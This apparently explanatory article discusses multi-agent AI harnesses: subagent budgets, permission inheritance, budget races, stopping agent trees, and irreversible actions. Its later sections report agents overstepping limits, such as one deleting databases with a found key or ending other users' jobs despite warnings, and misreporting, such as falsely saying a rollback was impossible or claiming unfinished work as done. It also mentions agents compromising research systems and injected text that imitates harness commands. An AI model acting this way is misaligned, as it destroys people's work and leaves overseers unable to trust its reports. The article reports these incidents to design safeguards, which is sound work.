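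The defaults are weakest on spending. OpenAI's API has no fixed limit on the total number of subagents. Codex has a token budget for the run, but OpenAI's sample configuration file (*示例配置*) lists it as under development and off by default. Anthropic's spending cap counts the subagents' requests too, but according to Kelly there is no cap unless the principal sets one. Without a cap, nothing in Anthropic's harness would stop the 960-subagent night described above.

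Anthropic also offers "dynamic workflows", in which the model writes a script that creates the subagents. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* advertises tens to hundreds of parallel subagents in one session. *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, a set of third-party notes, gives the limits as 16 subagents at once and 1,000 per run. A limit on the total number stops an endless loop, but at $2 per subagent, the loop would spend $2,000 first.

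Defaults can change quickly, so setting every limit explicitly is safer. Until June 9, 2026, subagents in Claude Code couldn't create subagents. An update then allowed five layers, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, and the default is now three. A principal who relied on the old behaviour would have needed to notice the update.

Telling the model not to delegate is a weaker protection than any of these limits. In its standard instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic tells Opus 5 not to create subagents unless asked, but it notes that this only influences the model's behavior and recommends setting the limits as well.

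### What a subagent knows

Suppose a company tells an orchestrator, "Find out why customers are paying late, but don't contact any of them." The orchestrator gives a subagent the task "Find out why invoice 4471 is unpaid" without passing on the restriction. The subagent has access to email and takes the obvious step of asking the customer. The orchestrator has contacted nobody and the subagent has followed its instructions exactly, but a customer has still been contacted against the company's instructions.

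Each added layer of delegation is another chance to lose a condition. If each of ten conditions has a 95% chance of being passed on at each handover, independently of the others, all ten get through one handover 60% of the time. They get through three handovers 21% of the time. The 95% is an invented figure, and a careful orchestrator might do much better, but with 155 subagents, even a rare omission is likely to happen somewhere.

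The harness can reduce this risk by giving every subagent the principal's standing instructions directly, instead of relying on the orchestrator to repeat them. Claude Code does this for most subagents with a CLAUDE.md file. Exceptions include the built-in Explore and Plan subagents, which start without the file to keep research fast and cheap. Explore can only read files, so it can't break a rule against changing them, but it could still open a folder that the principal has put off limits in CLAUDE.md.

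A condition may not reach the subagents even if the orchestrator has confirmed it. In *5.6 Custom agent profile + model selector not functioning*, a Codex user describes telling the orchestrator to use two cheaper types of subagent. The orchestrator confirmed this and explained which work it would give to each. A couple of hours later, the user's weekly allowance had fallen from 100% to 69%. According to the logs, every subagent had run on the expensive main model at a high reasoning setting. The user suspected a software fault. A principal can catch this kind of error by checking the first few subagents in the log instead of relying on the orchestrator's confirmation.

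Another solution is to copy the orchestrator's whole history into each subagent. The subagent receives every condition that is still in the history, but the copying can use a lot of tokens. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a Codex user describes leaving an orchestrator to work overnight in an old session with a long history. The run created 360 subagents, and the user woke to find 4% of the allowance left. On a second machine with the same set-up, 352 subagents had started from a new session. The user calculated that the first machine had used 2.6 times as many tokens, and blamed the copied history.

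The ratio is rough, because this was not a controlled experiment and the user also wrote that the second machine had consumed half as much. But the explanation is plausible and fits the arithmetic. Another user had Codex examine its own source code and reported that subagents inherit most of the parent's history by default. Under the earlier assumptions, a fresh subagent reads 2.55 million tokens over 50 turns. Starting with a copied history of 200,000 tokens adds another 10 million, because the copy goes to the model again on every turn.

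A written task with a fixed list of conditions attached is usually a better compromise. The list might take 500 tokens, which adds only 25,000 tokens over 50 turns. The harness should attach the list automatically, word for word, so orchestrators can't shorten it.

A subagent that has read a malicious website may also return a report containing text that looks like a command from the harness. Anthropic's harness scans each final message for such imitations and disarms them before the orchestrator reads it. The scan only matches particular patterns and never rewords the report, so it can't catch an ordinary sentence that is false.

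### What a subagent may do

The subagent in the invoice example could contact the customer only because it had access to email. An orchestrator may give a subagent only a fraction of its instructions while the harness gives the subagent all of the orchestrator's permissions, and having partial instructions and full permissions together is worse than having either alone.

By default, an agent often passes on all of its access to the agents it creates. In OpenAI's multi-agent API, every agent in the tree can use all the tools in the original request. OpenAI's documentation for another of its products for building agents says that subagents inherit the connected tools and their credentials, and share the same files. A key in a file that one agent can read is therefore available to all of them. Anthropic's harness gives a subagent every tool available to subagents unless the subagent's definition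 lists specific tools.

In Codex, subagents inherit the parent's sandbox, a boundary around the files and network connections that an agent can use. A principal can define a type of subagent that may only read files. But if the principal started the session with the "--yolo" option, which removes the sandbox and the approval requests, Codex applies that choice to new subagents even when their own settings differ. A subagent defined as read-only could then change files.

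A safer rule is to narrow authority at each handover. If $P$ is the set of things that the parent may do and $N$ is the set that the subagent's task requires, the subagent gets only what is in both:

$$P_{\text{child}} = P \cap N.$$

Under this rule, authority can only shrink as it moves down the tree. An orchestrator might have permission to read all invoices, send emails and spend $50. It could give a subagent permission to read invoices and spend $10, and that subagent could let another read only the March invoices and spend $2. No subagent in this branch can send an email, even if no one told it about the condition.

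The harness has to enforce the rule, because an orchestrator can misjudge what a task requires. The principal can also define the types of subagent in advance, such as a reviewer that can search documents but not edit them. In Anthropic's harness, the model can also create a general-purpose subagent that the principal never defined, so a principal who wants only the restricted types has to switch it off.

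Restricting a subagent's tools may also achieve less than it seems. A subagent without a file-editing tool can still change files if it can run commands, which is one reason to have a sandbox as well. Narrow permissions can also make a subagent's work less reliable. When a subagent in Anthropic's harness lacks a tool, it works without it and produces no error or request for permission. A research subagent without web access might answer from memory, and the orchestrator might not realise. The task instructions should require each subagent to report anything it could not check.

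An orchestrator also shouldn't be able to authorize an action just by claiming that the user approved it. If it writes "the user has approved this payment" in a subagent's task, that isn't evidence that the user did. Claude Code's auto mode takes a sensible approach to this in workflows. A classifier reviews agents' actions, and Anthropic says it doesn't treat a task written by the workflow's script as a request from the user.

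### Two agents, one budget

A shared budget can fail even if every agent checks it before spending. Suppose $10 is left and two agents each want to start an $8 job:

1. The first agent checks the budget, sees $10 and decides that the job is affordable.
2. Before the harness has recorded that spending, the second agent checks, also sees $10 and reaches the same conclusion.
3. Both jobs start, and together they cost $16.

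Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which operation happens first. More agents make the problem worse. If 20 agents check the budget at the same moment, they can spend $160 when only $10 remains.

Khan tested what happens when a programmer forgets to protect a shared budget. The unprotected version overspent in all 30 trials, while three protected versions never overspent. One was a simple Python counter with a lock, which makes the second agent wait until the first has checked the budget and subtracted its share. In the example, the second agent would then find only $2 left and not start.

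The result, which Khan describes as deterministic, convincingly demonstrates the mechanism but can't show how often real programmers make the mistake.

Khan's own software prevents the mistake differently, by representing a budget as an object with a single owner. Once the orchestrator hands a budget to a subagent, the orchestrator no longer has it, and a program that tries to use it twice won't compile. A programmer can't forget to apply this check, as they could with a lock. In separate delegation tests, spending stayed within all 60 total budgets and all 180 budgets for individual subagents. But the software is written in Rust, which none of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue use, so a lock is the more practical fix for most of them. Khan's guarantee also covers only a single running program, so agents spread over several machines need a shared service that hands out portions of the budget.

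Giving each subagent its own portion of the budget avoids the race, but one subagent can run out while others have money left. Suppose an orchestrator divides $100 equally among five subagents. If one needs $35 and the others need $10 each, the first runs out at $20 even though the whole job would have cost only $75. Returning unspent money to the orchestrator as each subagent finishes solves most of this problem. This works less well if the expensive subagent runs out before the others finish, so the harness should let it save its work and wait.

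Spending can slightly exceed a cap even when the cap covers the whole tree of agents. In an example from Anthropic's documentation with a $5 cap and up to five subagents at once, the final cost can exceed $5, probably because several subagents can have calls in progress when spending reaches the cap.

### Stopping the whole tree

Stopping the orchestrator doesn't necessarily stop its subagents. A subagent that keeps working after its orchestrator has stopped is called an orphaned subagent. Nobody is waiting for its results, but it can still spend money and change files, and the principal may believe that the run is over.

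Subagents often work independently enough that they could keep running after a user tries to stop them. In Anthropic's harness, they run in the background by default while the orchestrator does other work. When a user stops a workflow, the run stays on the screen until all its agents' processes have exited, and stopping it again sends the remaining processes another signal. The harness also won't restart the workflow until the old agents have exited, because two copies of the same agents could otherwise work side by side. OpenClaw documents a "cascade stop", which passes a stop down through the layers of agents.

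If a Claude Code workflow reaches the user's subscription limit, its agents may wait for the limit to reset and then continue on their own. A user who sees activity stop in the evening and assumes the run has ended could find it working again in the morning.

Restarting a workflow can repeat actions that subagents have already taken. When a user stops a whole workflow and restarts it with the same script, subagents that had finished return their saved results, and those that were still working start again. But if the user stops just one subagent, Anthropic's harness counts the stop as a failure. If a script started subagents A, B, C and D in that order and the user stopped B, a restart repeats B, C and D, even if C and D had finished. Repeating a search only uses more tokens, but if C had sent invoices, customers might get them twice.

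Anthropic's harness also restarts a subagent automatically, with the same task, if its output stalls for long enough. The new attempt doesn't receive the old one's history, but any files the old attempt changed stay changed. The new attempt may therefore find a half-finished edit and be unable to tell where it came from. Giving each attempt a fresh copy of the files would avoid this.

To stop a tree reliably, a harness should first refuse to create new subagents, since otherwise one could appear while the others are shutting down. It can then signal every subagent in every layer to stop, give them a short time to save their work, and end any that remain. After that, it has to deal with what they started, such as separate programs and rented machines. As a last step, it helps to cancel the run's keys so that any orphan the harness missed can't use them to spend money.

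Time limits help when the stop signal fails. Codex has an experimental feature that creates one subagent for each row of a table and, by default, lets each one work for at most 30 minutes. Without such a limit, a forgotten subagent could run all weekend. However, a task that needs 40 minutes will fail unless the principal raises the limit or the subagent saves its progress.

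## What can go wrong when an agent ends a line of work?

An agent can make no mistakes in shutting down a line of work and still have chosen the wrong one to shut down. The harm depends on what it ended.

Abandoning an approach is usually the mildest case. An agent trying to speed up a website might give up on compressing the images and turn to the database. If it kept notes, somebody can return to the images later.

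Stopping a subagent or a running experiment tends to waste the work it has already done. Subagents normally report only at the end, so an orchestrator that stops one 50 minutes into a one-hour task may get nothing from those 50 minutes. An experiment that has saved no intermediate results has to start again from the beginning.

An agent can also shut down a job that belongs to someone else, such as a colleague's calculation on a shared computer. That person loses work even though they never chose to use an agent, and they may not find out that one was responsible. Even if the agent is right that the job is useless, it has no authority to end it.

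### 48 units instead of 256

An agent with 16 ideas and enough money to finish three has to stop most of them before it knows how they would have turned out. A standard method is successive halving, which gives every idea a small budget, drops the worse-performing half, gives the rest more, and repeats until one is left.

Take 16 designs for a forecasting program, each of which needs 16 units of computing to train fully. The agent sets checkpoints at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, where it saves each candidate's state and compares the scores. Survivors resume from their saved state:

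| Stage | Candidates | Units each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 1 to 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 to 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 to 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 to 16 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The total is 48 units, while finishing all 16 designs would take 256. Few principals would use five times as many units to avoid ever dropping a good design.

But a design that ranks ninth at 1 unit is eliminated, even if it would have won at 16. This can happen by chance, because early scores are noisy. It can also happen systematically, as when a large model trails a small one on a small computing budget and overtakes it on a bigger one, which is common. Repeating the contest wouldn't help such a design, since it would lose the first round every time.

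Waiting longer before dropping the first designs helps, but it raises the total. The total rises to 80 if the agent first drops designs at 2 units, 128 at 4 units, and 192 at 8 units.

An agent can be right to drop a line of work that would have succeeded. If finishing the work costs $100 and a worthwhile result is worth $1,000, finishing is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 10%. An agent that drops lines with a 5% chance is deciding well, although one in 20 of them would have succeeded. So to judge an agent's decisions to stop, a principal needs to know what share of the stopped lines would have produced a worthwhile result.

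### Why wrongful stops stay hidden

Principals rarely know that share. If an agent continues a hopeless line of work, the principal eventually sees a bill and a poor result, but if it stops a good one, the principal never sees the result that would have revealed the mistake. Employers likewise never see how the applicants they rejected would have done.

The log doesn't help much. It may show that design nine scored badly after 1 unit, which is why the agent dropped it, but that score is weak evidence of how the design would have scored after 16.

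A report that covers only the surviving designs also exaggerates how good they are. If all 16 designs are equally good and each score includes normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will on average be about 1.8 points above the true value. An agent that reports only that design will appear to have found an improvement, even though the design is no better than the other 15. A principal who saw all 16 scores might notice this.

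Testing the winner again on fresh data gives an honest figure for the winner. It reveals nothing about the designs that the agent dropped.

### Continuing a few at random

The direct way to measure wrongful stops is to finish some of the lines that the agent wanted to end:

1. Before the run, the principal defines a worthwhile result, for example a forecast error at least 5% below that of the current program.
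2. Whenever the agent decides to stop a line, the harness draws a random number. Nine times in ten it carries out the stop.
3. One time in ten it lets the line continue to its full length, on a separate budget.
4. Someone compares the finished lines with the definition from the first step.

The harness should draw the sample. If the agent chose it, it might pick the lines of work it was least sure about, which would make its judgement look worse than it is, or the most hopeless ones, which would make its judgement look better.

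Suppose three of 20 continued lines prove worthwhile. The best estimate is that 15% of the agent's stops were wrongful in this sense, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Three or more worthwhile lines in 20 would be rare if the true rate were 3%, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were 38%.

In the $100 example, finishing a line is worth the money if its chance of success is above 10%. The interval includes rates above 10%, which would mean the agent stops too much, and rates below 10%, which would mean it should stop even more. Fifteen successes among 100 lines would narrow the interval to about 9% to 24%, which still includes rates on both sides of 10%. Settling the question would take about 200 lines. Even a perfect result, with no successes in 20 lines, is compatible with a success rate of up to 17%.

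Lines of work from the same run also tend to resemble each other. Twenty variations on one idea may all succeed or all fail, so a sample of lines from many runs is more informative than the same number from one run.

The check is affordable for someone who runs agents regularly. In the 16-design contest, a randomly chosen loser needs another 14 units on average, so continuing one loser per contest raises the cost from 48 units to about 62. This recovers some of the money when a continued line turns out to be worthwhile, because the principal can use the result. For a single run with a handful of lines, the sample would be too small to learn much from, and the money is probably better spent on making the first cut later.

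### How well agents choose experiments

The most detailed evidence on this is about AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently 20 models and 24 human experts plan experiments and learn from the results. It used eight open-ended tasks on subjects such as selecting training data, with at least two experts for each task. The models and experts only proposed and interpreted experiments. A separate agent, always running on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful Nvidia processor, within a limit of 120 hours overall.

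The main measure is the computing time the best expert attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the model's computing time to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably more efficient than the best expert attempts, although the margin could be small. Each attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

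A current model can be very good at directing research overall, but records of individual attempts show that it does less well on the decisions that matter for stopping. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Without a repeat, it's hard to know whether the gap between eighth and ninth place is more than random variation.

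The experts also asked more questions than the models while they waited. A silent experiment may be slow or stuck, and the two look the same from outside. Jaffe and Sherburn provided a helper model that could read the coding agent's log and answer questions about its progress. All 24 experts used it, asking a median of 28 questions per attempt. The models used it in 69% of their attempts, asking a median of four questions in those attempts.

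Both models and experts could cancel an experiment at any time. Fable 5.1 rarely did so unless there was a technical fault, partly because it bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. Letting experiments run wastes computing on ideas that are already failing, but it also avoids cancelling experiments that start slowly and would improve later. Older models were even less likely to abandon an approach. OpenAI's o1, for example, often spent the rest of its budget adjusting the settings of its first valid solution.

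One result comes close to a continuation check for whole runs. The rules required every model to use its full 40-hour budget, so the results include any progress that a principal would have missed by stopping early. In the last ten hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts still improved on their chosen solution, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. A principal who ended every Fable 5.1 attempt at 30 hours would have saved a quarter of the computing but missed these improvements, and how much that matters depends on their size.

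Clearer plans for stopping may help. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 in a harness that made it think for longer between experiments. The model then often predicted results and listed the conditions under which it would end a running experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version and cost 53% more. But the interval for that efficiency ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. The model also searched the literature more widely, so the stopping conditions may not have contributed to any gain.

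Deciding when to stop is easier on these tasks than in most real work, because each task came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant, but one would expect a drop, since an agent that has to invent its own measure of progress will sometimes abandon a line of work because the measure is bad.

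The benchmark doesn't count the experiments a model was wrong to cancel. A model could cancel a very good experiment and still score well by finding another good one. Someone would have to let a cancelled experiment finish to learn what it would have yielded, but in this set-up a cancellation killed the coding agent and everything it had started.

### Choosing before any results exist

An agent may reject a line of work before starting it because it decides that the work isn't worth trying. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a version of this choice in *TASTE*, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the estimated agreement among the researchers was 77%. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error with 92 pairs is about ten points, so the model did barely better than chance.

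That is a poor result on relatively clear cases, since Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which the researchers felt strongly confident. But it measures only agreement with the researchers, who may have been wrong about some pairs, since nobody carried out both proposals in each pair to see which was better.

Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts, given a description of each experiment and the results that came before it. The models' errors were about halfway between those of a naive rule, which predicts that the next score will equal the last one, and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. An agent that predicts this well can reasonably skip some experiments, but it should expect some of its predictions to be wrong.

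### What OpenAI's figures add

OpenAI's November figures come from real research work instead of a benchmark. Besides the rise for two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI estimated that agents' success rate on tasks worth four to eight hours of human work rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The kind of task mattered a lot:

| Kind of task | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
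| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to serve models | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and cover August to October.

Monitoring is the task closest to stopping, because an agent has to notice that a run is failing before it can sensibly end it. An agent that ends a faulty training run to start a corrected one moves from monitoring, which it does best, to launching, which it completes alone about a third of the time. If the relaunch fails at midnight, the machines may sit idle until somebody arrives in the morning. The agent can avoid this by preparing and testing the replacement before it ends the old run, as long as there is a spare machine to test it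 on.

Infobae notes that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers handed over. The success rates also don't separate good decisions to stop from bad ones. An agent could complete a monitoring task by ending a run that looked unstable, and nobody would learn whether the run would have recovered. TechRadar reports that agents still struggled with research judgement and experiment planning, and that work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

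### Finishing too soon

Premature termination means ending a task before it is complete. An agent can do this by accident, because a reply without a tool call usually ends the run. For example, an agent that replies "I have checked the first 20 files and will now check the rest" without calling a tool will usually stop after those 20 files.

In early trials for TasteVal, the coding agent sometimes gave up when it was making too little progress, and at other times faults at the model's provider interrupted it. Each experiment was supposed to end with a report, so Jaffe and Sherburn could tell when the agent had stopped when it shouldn't have. They added safeguards that restarted it whenever this happened.

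The principal has more trouble noticing that work is unfinished if the agent presents it as finished. Anthropic (2026) ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another model look for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including false claims to have completed a task. Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor on seven of the eight, including this one. The scores are useful for comparing models but don't show how often the behaviour happens in real work, because many of the sessions were unlikely to prompt it.

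A harness that never lets an agent stop creates the opposite problem, because the agent continues work it should end. When Anthropic reviewed the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group in 2026, it found cases where the model retried a failed action hundreds of times despite mounting evidence that the action could not work. Anthropic employees who used the final model also reported that it kept going when it should have waited for a person.

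Anthropic also tests for this kind of stubbornness in an evaluation of more than 100 programming tasks. Among other things, it grades whether a model that fails changes its approach or repeats it. Mythos Preview scored higher than two earlier Claude models. Agents score better for moving on, which is usually right, but an agent can abandon an approach that needed only one more correction.

A sensible harness, the software that runs the agent, lets the agent end its work in two ways. The agent can submit finished work, which the harness checks against a list of required items, or it can report that it is blocked and explain why. The check catches an agent that stopped after 20 files when more were required, but not one that opened every file without reading any of them properly.

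### Ending other people's jobs

The best-documented case of an agent ending too much also involves Mythos Preview. A researcher at Anthropic asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation, a test of another model, which was running on a server but no longer producing useful results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts that the agent shut down more jobs than the researcher had asked it to. According to Anthropic's system card, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, the agent took down all similar evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful about this.

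The researcher's decision to stop the evaluation was sound, and the agent did stop it. The only failure was in the scope of what the agent shut down. Choosing experiments carefully would not have prevented this, nor would a spending cap, because shutting things down costs almost nothing.

This is one incident with an early version, so it doesn't show how often agents do such things. Anthropic reports that the model took reckless or destructive actions less often than its predecessors, but that the consequences tended to be worse when it did. This makes it harder to decide how much to supervise an agent, because people become less watchful after a long stretch without trouble, and the rare accident does more damage.

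Testing before release is also unlikely to reveal such cases. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing it in its internal agent tools, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. This is partly because rare behaviour takes many sessions to observe. If an agent ends somebody else's job once in 10,000 sessions, testers need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it once. The test environment must also contain other people's jobs, because otherwise the agent cannot end one by mistake.

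The general problem persists in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. That statement covers many kinds of action, so we can't tell from it whether ending other people's jobs has become rarer.

An agent can end the wrong job in several ordinary ways. It might tell the computer to stop every program called "evaluate" when six colleagues are running programs with that name. It might assume a job has crashed when it is only waiting for data. Computers also reuse the numbers that identify running programs. If an agent notes that its job is number 812 and comes back an hour later to stop it, that job may have finished and the number may now belong to somebody else's.

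### Checkpoints, reasons and owners

An agent can often resume work it has stopped if it saved the state. If it drops a design at 8 units and the winner later disappoints, finishing the dropped design takes 8 more units from its checkpoint, instead of 16 from scratch. Checkpoints also reduce the total that successive halving uses from 80 units to 48, because the surviving designs don't have to restart from zero at each stage.

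The usual objection to saving work is the cost of storage, which is often small. At two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping 50 gigabytes for each of the 15 losing designs costs $15 a month. Saving also takes time, and a job that pauses to save for one minute in every 30 loses about 3% of its working time. That is worthwhile for a job that runs for many hours but pointless for one that runs for ten minutes.

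It is also easier for people to stop work quickly in an emergency if stopping doesn't destroy it. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some of the training later resumed under tighter security.

Recording the agent's reason for stopping a line of work helps the principal to judge the decision afterwards. The harness can require this by refusing any stop request that does not include a reason. A useful record might read: "Design 9, stopped at 1 unit. Score 61.2; eighth place scored 61.5. Identical runs differ by about 0.8. State saved; 15 units to finish." From this, a reader can see that the agent dropped the design over a difference smaller than the noise, which would not be clear from a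 record that read only "Design 9 underperformed".

The agent should write down its stopping rule before the experiment starts, because a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any decision after making it. Each record takes perhaps a hundred tokens to write. Reading the records is the larger burden, and no principal will read 400 of them. A program can pick out the ones worth reading, such as records of stops where the difference was smaller than the noise, or of 30 stops in a row with the same technical fault.

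For other people's jobs, neither checkpoints nor reasons are enough, and the harness has to check who owns the job:

1. When a run starts a job, the harness attaches a label that identifies the run.
2. To end a job, the agent has to name that one job. The harness rejects requests to end everything that matches a name or pattern.
3. At the moment of the stop, the harness looks up the label. If the job belongs to the same run, the stop goes ahead.
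4. If the label is missing or belongs to another run, the harness refuses and tells the agent whom to ask.

Numbers like 812 get reused, so the check has to happen at the moment of the stop. The agent also has to be unable to bypass it. An agent with a shell, which lets it type commands directly to the computer, could end programs without using the harness's stop tool. Giving each run its own user account prevents this, because the operating system normally stops one ordinary user from ending another's programs. If a whole team shares one account, the operating system doesn't separate their jobs, and the agent can end all of them.

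Ownership checks will sometimes protect jobs that should be ended. If a colleague forgets a job on a $4-an-hour machine and leaves for a two-week holiday, the job costs $1,344 over that time, and an agent that notices it on the first day can only report it. Most teams already have an administrator who can deal with such a report in a few minutes. For urgent cases, the team could let agents suspend another person's job so that the owner can resume it later. Suspending a job is safer than ending it, but the suspended program can still lose its network connections or delay other programs that are waiting for it.

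## Which steps cannot be undone, and what do they cost?

A colleague can resume a suspended job, but deleted data may never come back. Most actions fall somewhere between, so irreversibility is a matter of degree. One way to grade an action is to add up the loss if it turns out to be a mistake:

$$L = C + cT + D,$$

where $C$ is the direct cost of restoring things, $T$ is the time this takes, $c$ is the cost of each hour of waiting, and $D$ is the value of whatever never comes back.

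Suppose an agent deletes an online shop's order database at 11 a.m., and the latest backup dates from 2 a.m. A technician charges $300 and needs three hours to restore it, during which the shop loses $400 an hour. The shop also loses nine hours of orders, worth $2,000, which brings the total loss to $3,500. Railway, a company that hosts databases, also offers point-in-time recovery, which can restore a database to any moment within a certain period, not just to the last backup. That would recover the missing orders and reduce the loss to $1,500.

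Common actions differ enormously on this scale:

| Action | How to undo it | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control | One command, in seconds | Changes nobody had saved as a version |
| Deleting data that has a backup | Restore it, in minutes or hours | Changes since the backup |
| Deleting data without a backup | Recreate it, in days or months, if possible | Whatever nobody can recreate |
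| Making a payment | Ask for a refund, in days or weeks | Fees, or everything if the recipient refuses |
| Sending a message | Send a correction | The recipient has already read it |
| Leaking a password or key | Replace it, in minutes | Whatever somebody took with it first |
| Leaking personal records | No method | Their secrecy |

The first row is less safe than it looks, because version control software such as Git stores successive versions of only the files it tracks. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that it misses files outside the project and files the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. It also keeps the history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

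A backup may also fail when somebody needs it. In 2026, the makers of a Swedish television competition lost the finished edit of a season weeks before its premiere, and their backup system failed. The raw footage survived, so they could edit the season again. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* put the lost work at several hundred days and the new premiere in 2027. Sources for the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent with access to the server, but the broadcaster attributed the loss to "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Because the cause is disputed, the case is poor evidence about agents, but it shows how much work it can take to recreate something even when the raw material survives.

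### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was experimenting with an agent made by Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, when the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, wouldn't work. That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data manually.

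A principal who believed the agent that the data was unrecoverable might have started rebuilding the database from scratch, or overwritten the copy that could have restored it. After a deletion, it is safer to check the hosting service's records than to ask the agent whether the data is recoverable. Replit's chief executive said the company had begun automatically separating test databases from live ones and had improved its rollback system.

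*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) describes in detail the chain of events through which the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a database in February 2026. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud machines and keeps a list of them in a "state file".

1. Grigorev started moving a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, from a new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began creating duplicates.
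2. Grigorev cancelled this and told Claude Code to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of machines.
3. The agent unpacked the old file, which replaced the current one. The old file also listed the live machines of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses.
4. The agent announced that Terraform's "destroy" command would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't stop it. The command deleted everything on the list, including 2.5 years of homework and projects.

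The automatic backups disappeared with the database. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get a fast reply, he had upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud costs. The website and the course platform shared one set-up, against Claude's advice, because this saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Fortune (2026) correctly traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop, but the mistake did harm only because a single command could delete the database and its backups together.

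Grigorev now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, a program creates a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it to check that it works. He has also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar loss on April 24, 2026. Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call to Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the backups were on the same volume, or storage unit, as the live data. The company was left with a three-month-old copy, and newer bookings had to be pieced together from payment records and emails. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding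 agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own description of the incident, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a key on the user's machine that gave access to the whole Railway account. If a person had deleted the volume through Railway's website, they would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent called Railway's API directly, which deleted the volume immediately, with no such window.

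Tom's Hardware reported that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. Customers could not have counted on this, however. Someone who had lost a volume through the API 11 days before PocketOS did was told in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS rescue, another customer deleted the contents of a database and asked for the same help. Railway replied in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that this was a very different situation, because its safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume.

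Deletions through the API now also take effect after 48 hours. At the earlier storage price of two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a deleted 500-gigabyte volume for two days costs about 67 cents.

### What it is worth to wait

During those 48 hours, someone may discover that the data matters. Economists call the value of such a delay quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action.

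The idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). Suppose a planner must decide whether to build on a wild valley without knowing how much people will value it in future. A planner who waits can still build next year, but one who builds now can't undo it after learning that the valley was precious. A planner who expects to learn more should therefore be more reluctant to build than one who ignores that prospect. This holds even for a planner who cares only about the average result and isn't averse to risk.

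An agent faces the same problem when it wants to free some disk space. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will need a dataset next month, and recreating it would cost $5,000. Deleting it now loses $0.10 \times \$5{,}000 = \$500$ on average. Storing it until the answer is known costs $100, so waiting saves $400 on average. In general, with a probability $p$ that somebody needs the data, a cost $R$ to recreate it and a cost $s$ to store it until the answer is known, waiting is worthwhile if

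$$s < pR.$$

Waiting is worthwhile here if the chance that somebody needs the data is above 2%. The agent doesn't need a precise estimate, because 5% and 30% lead to the same decision.

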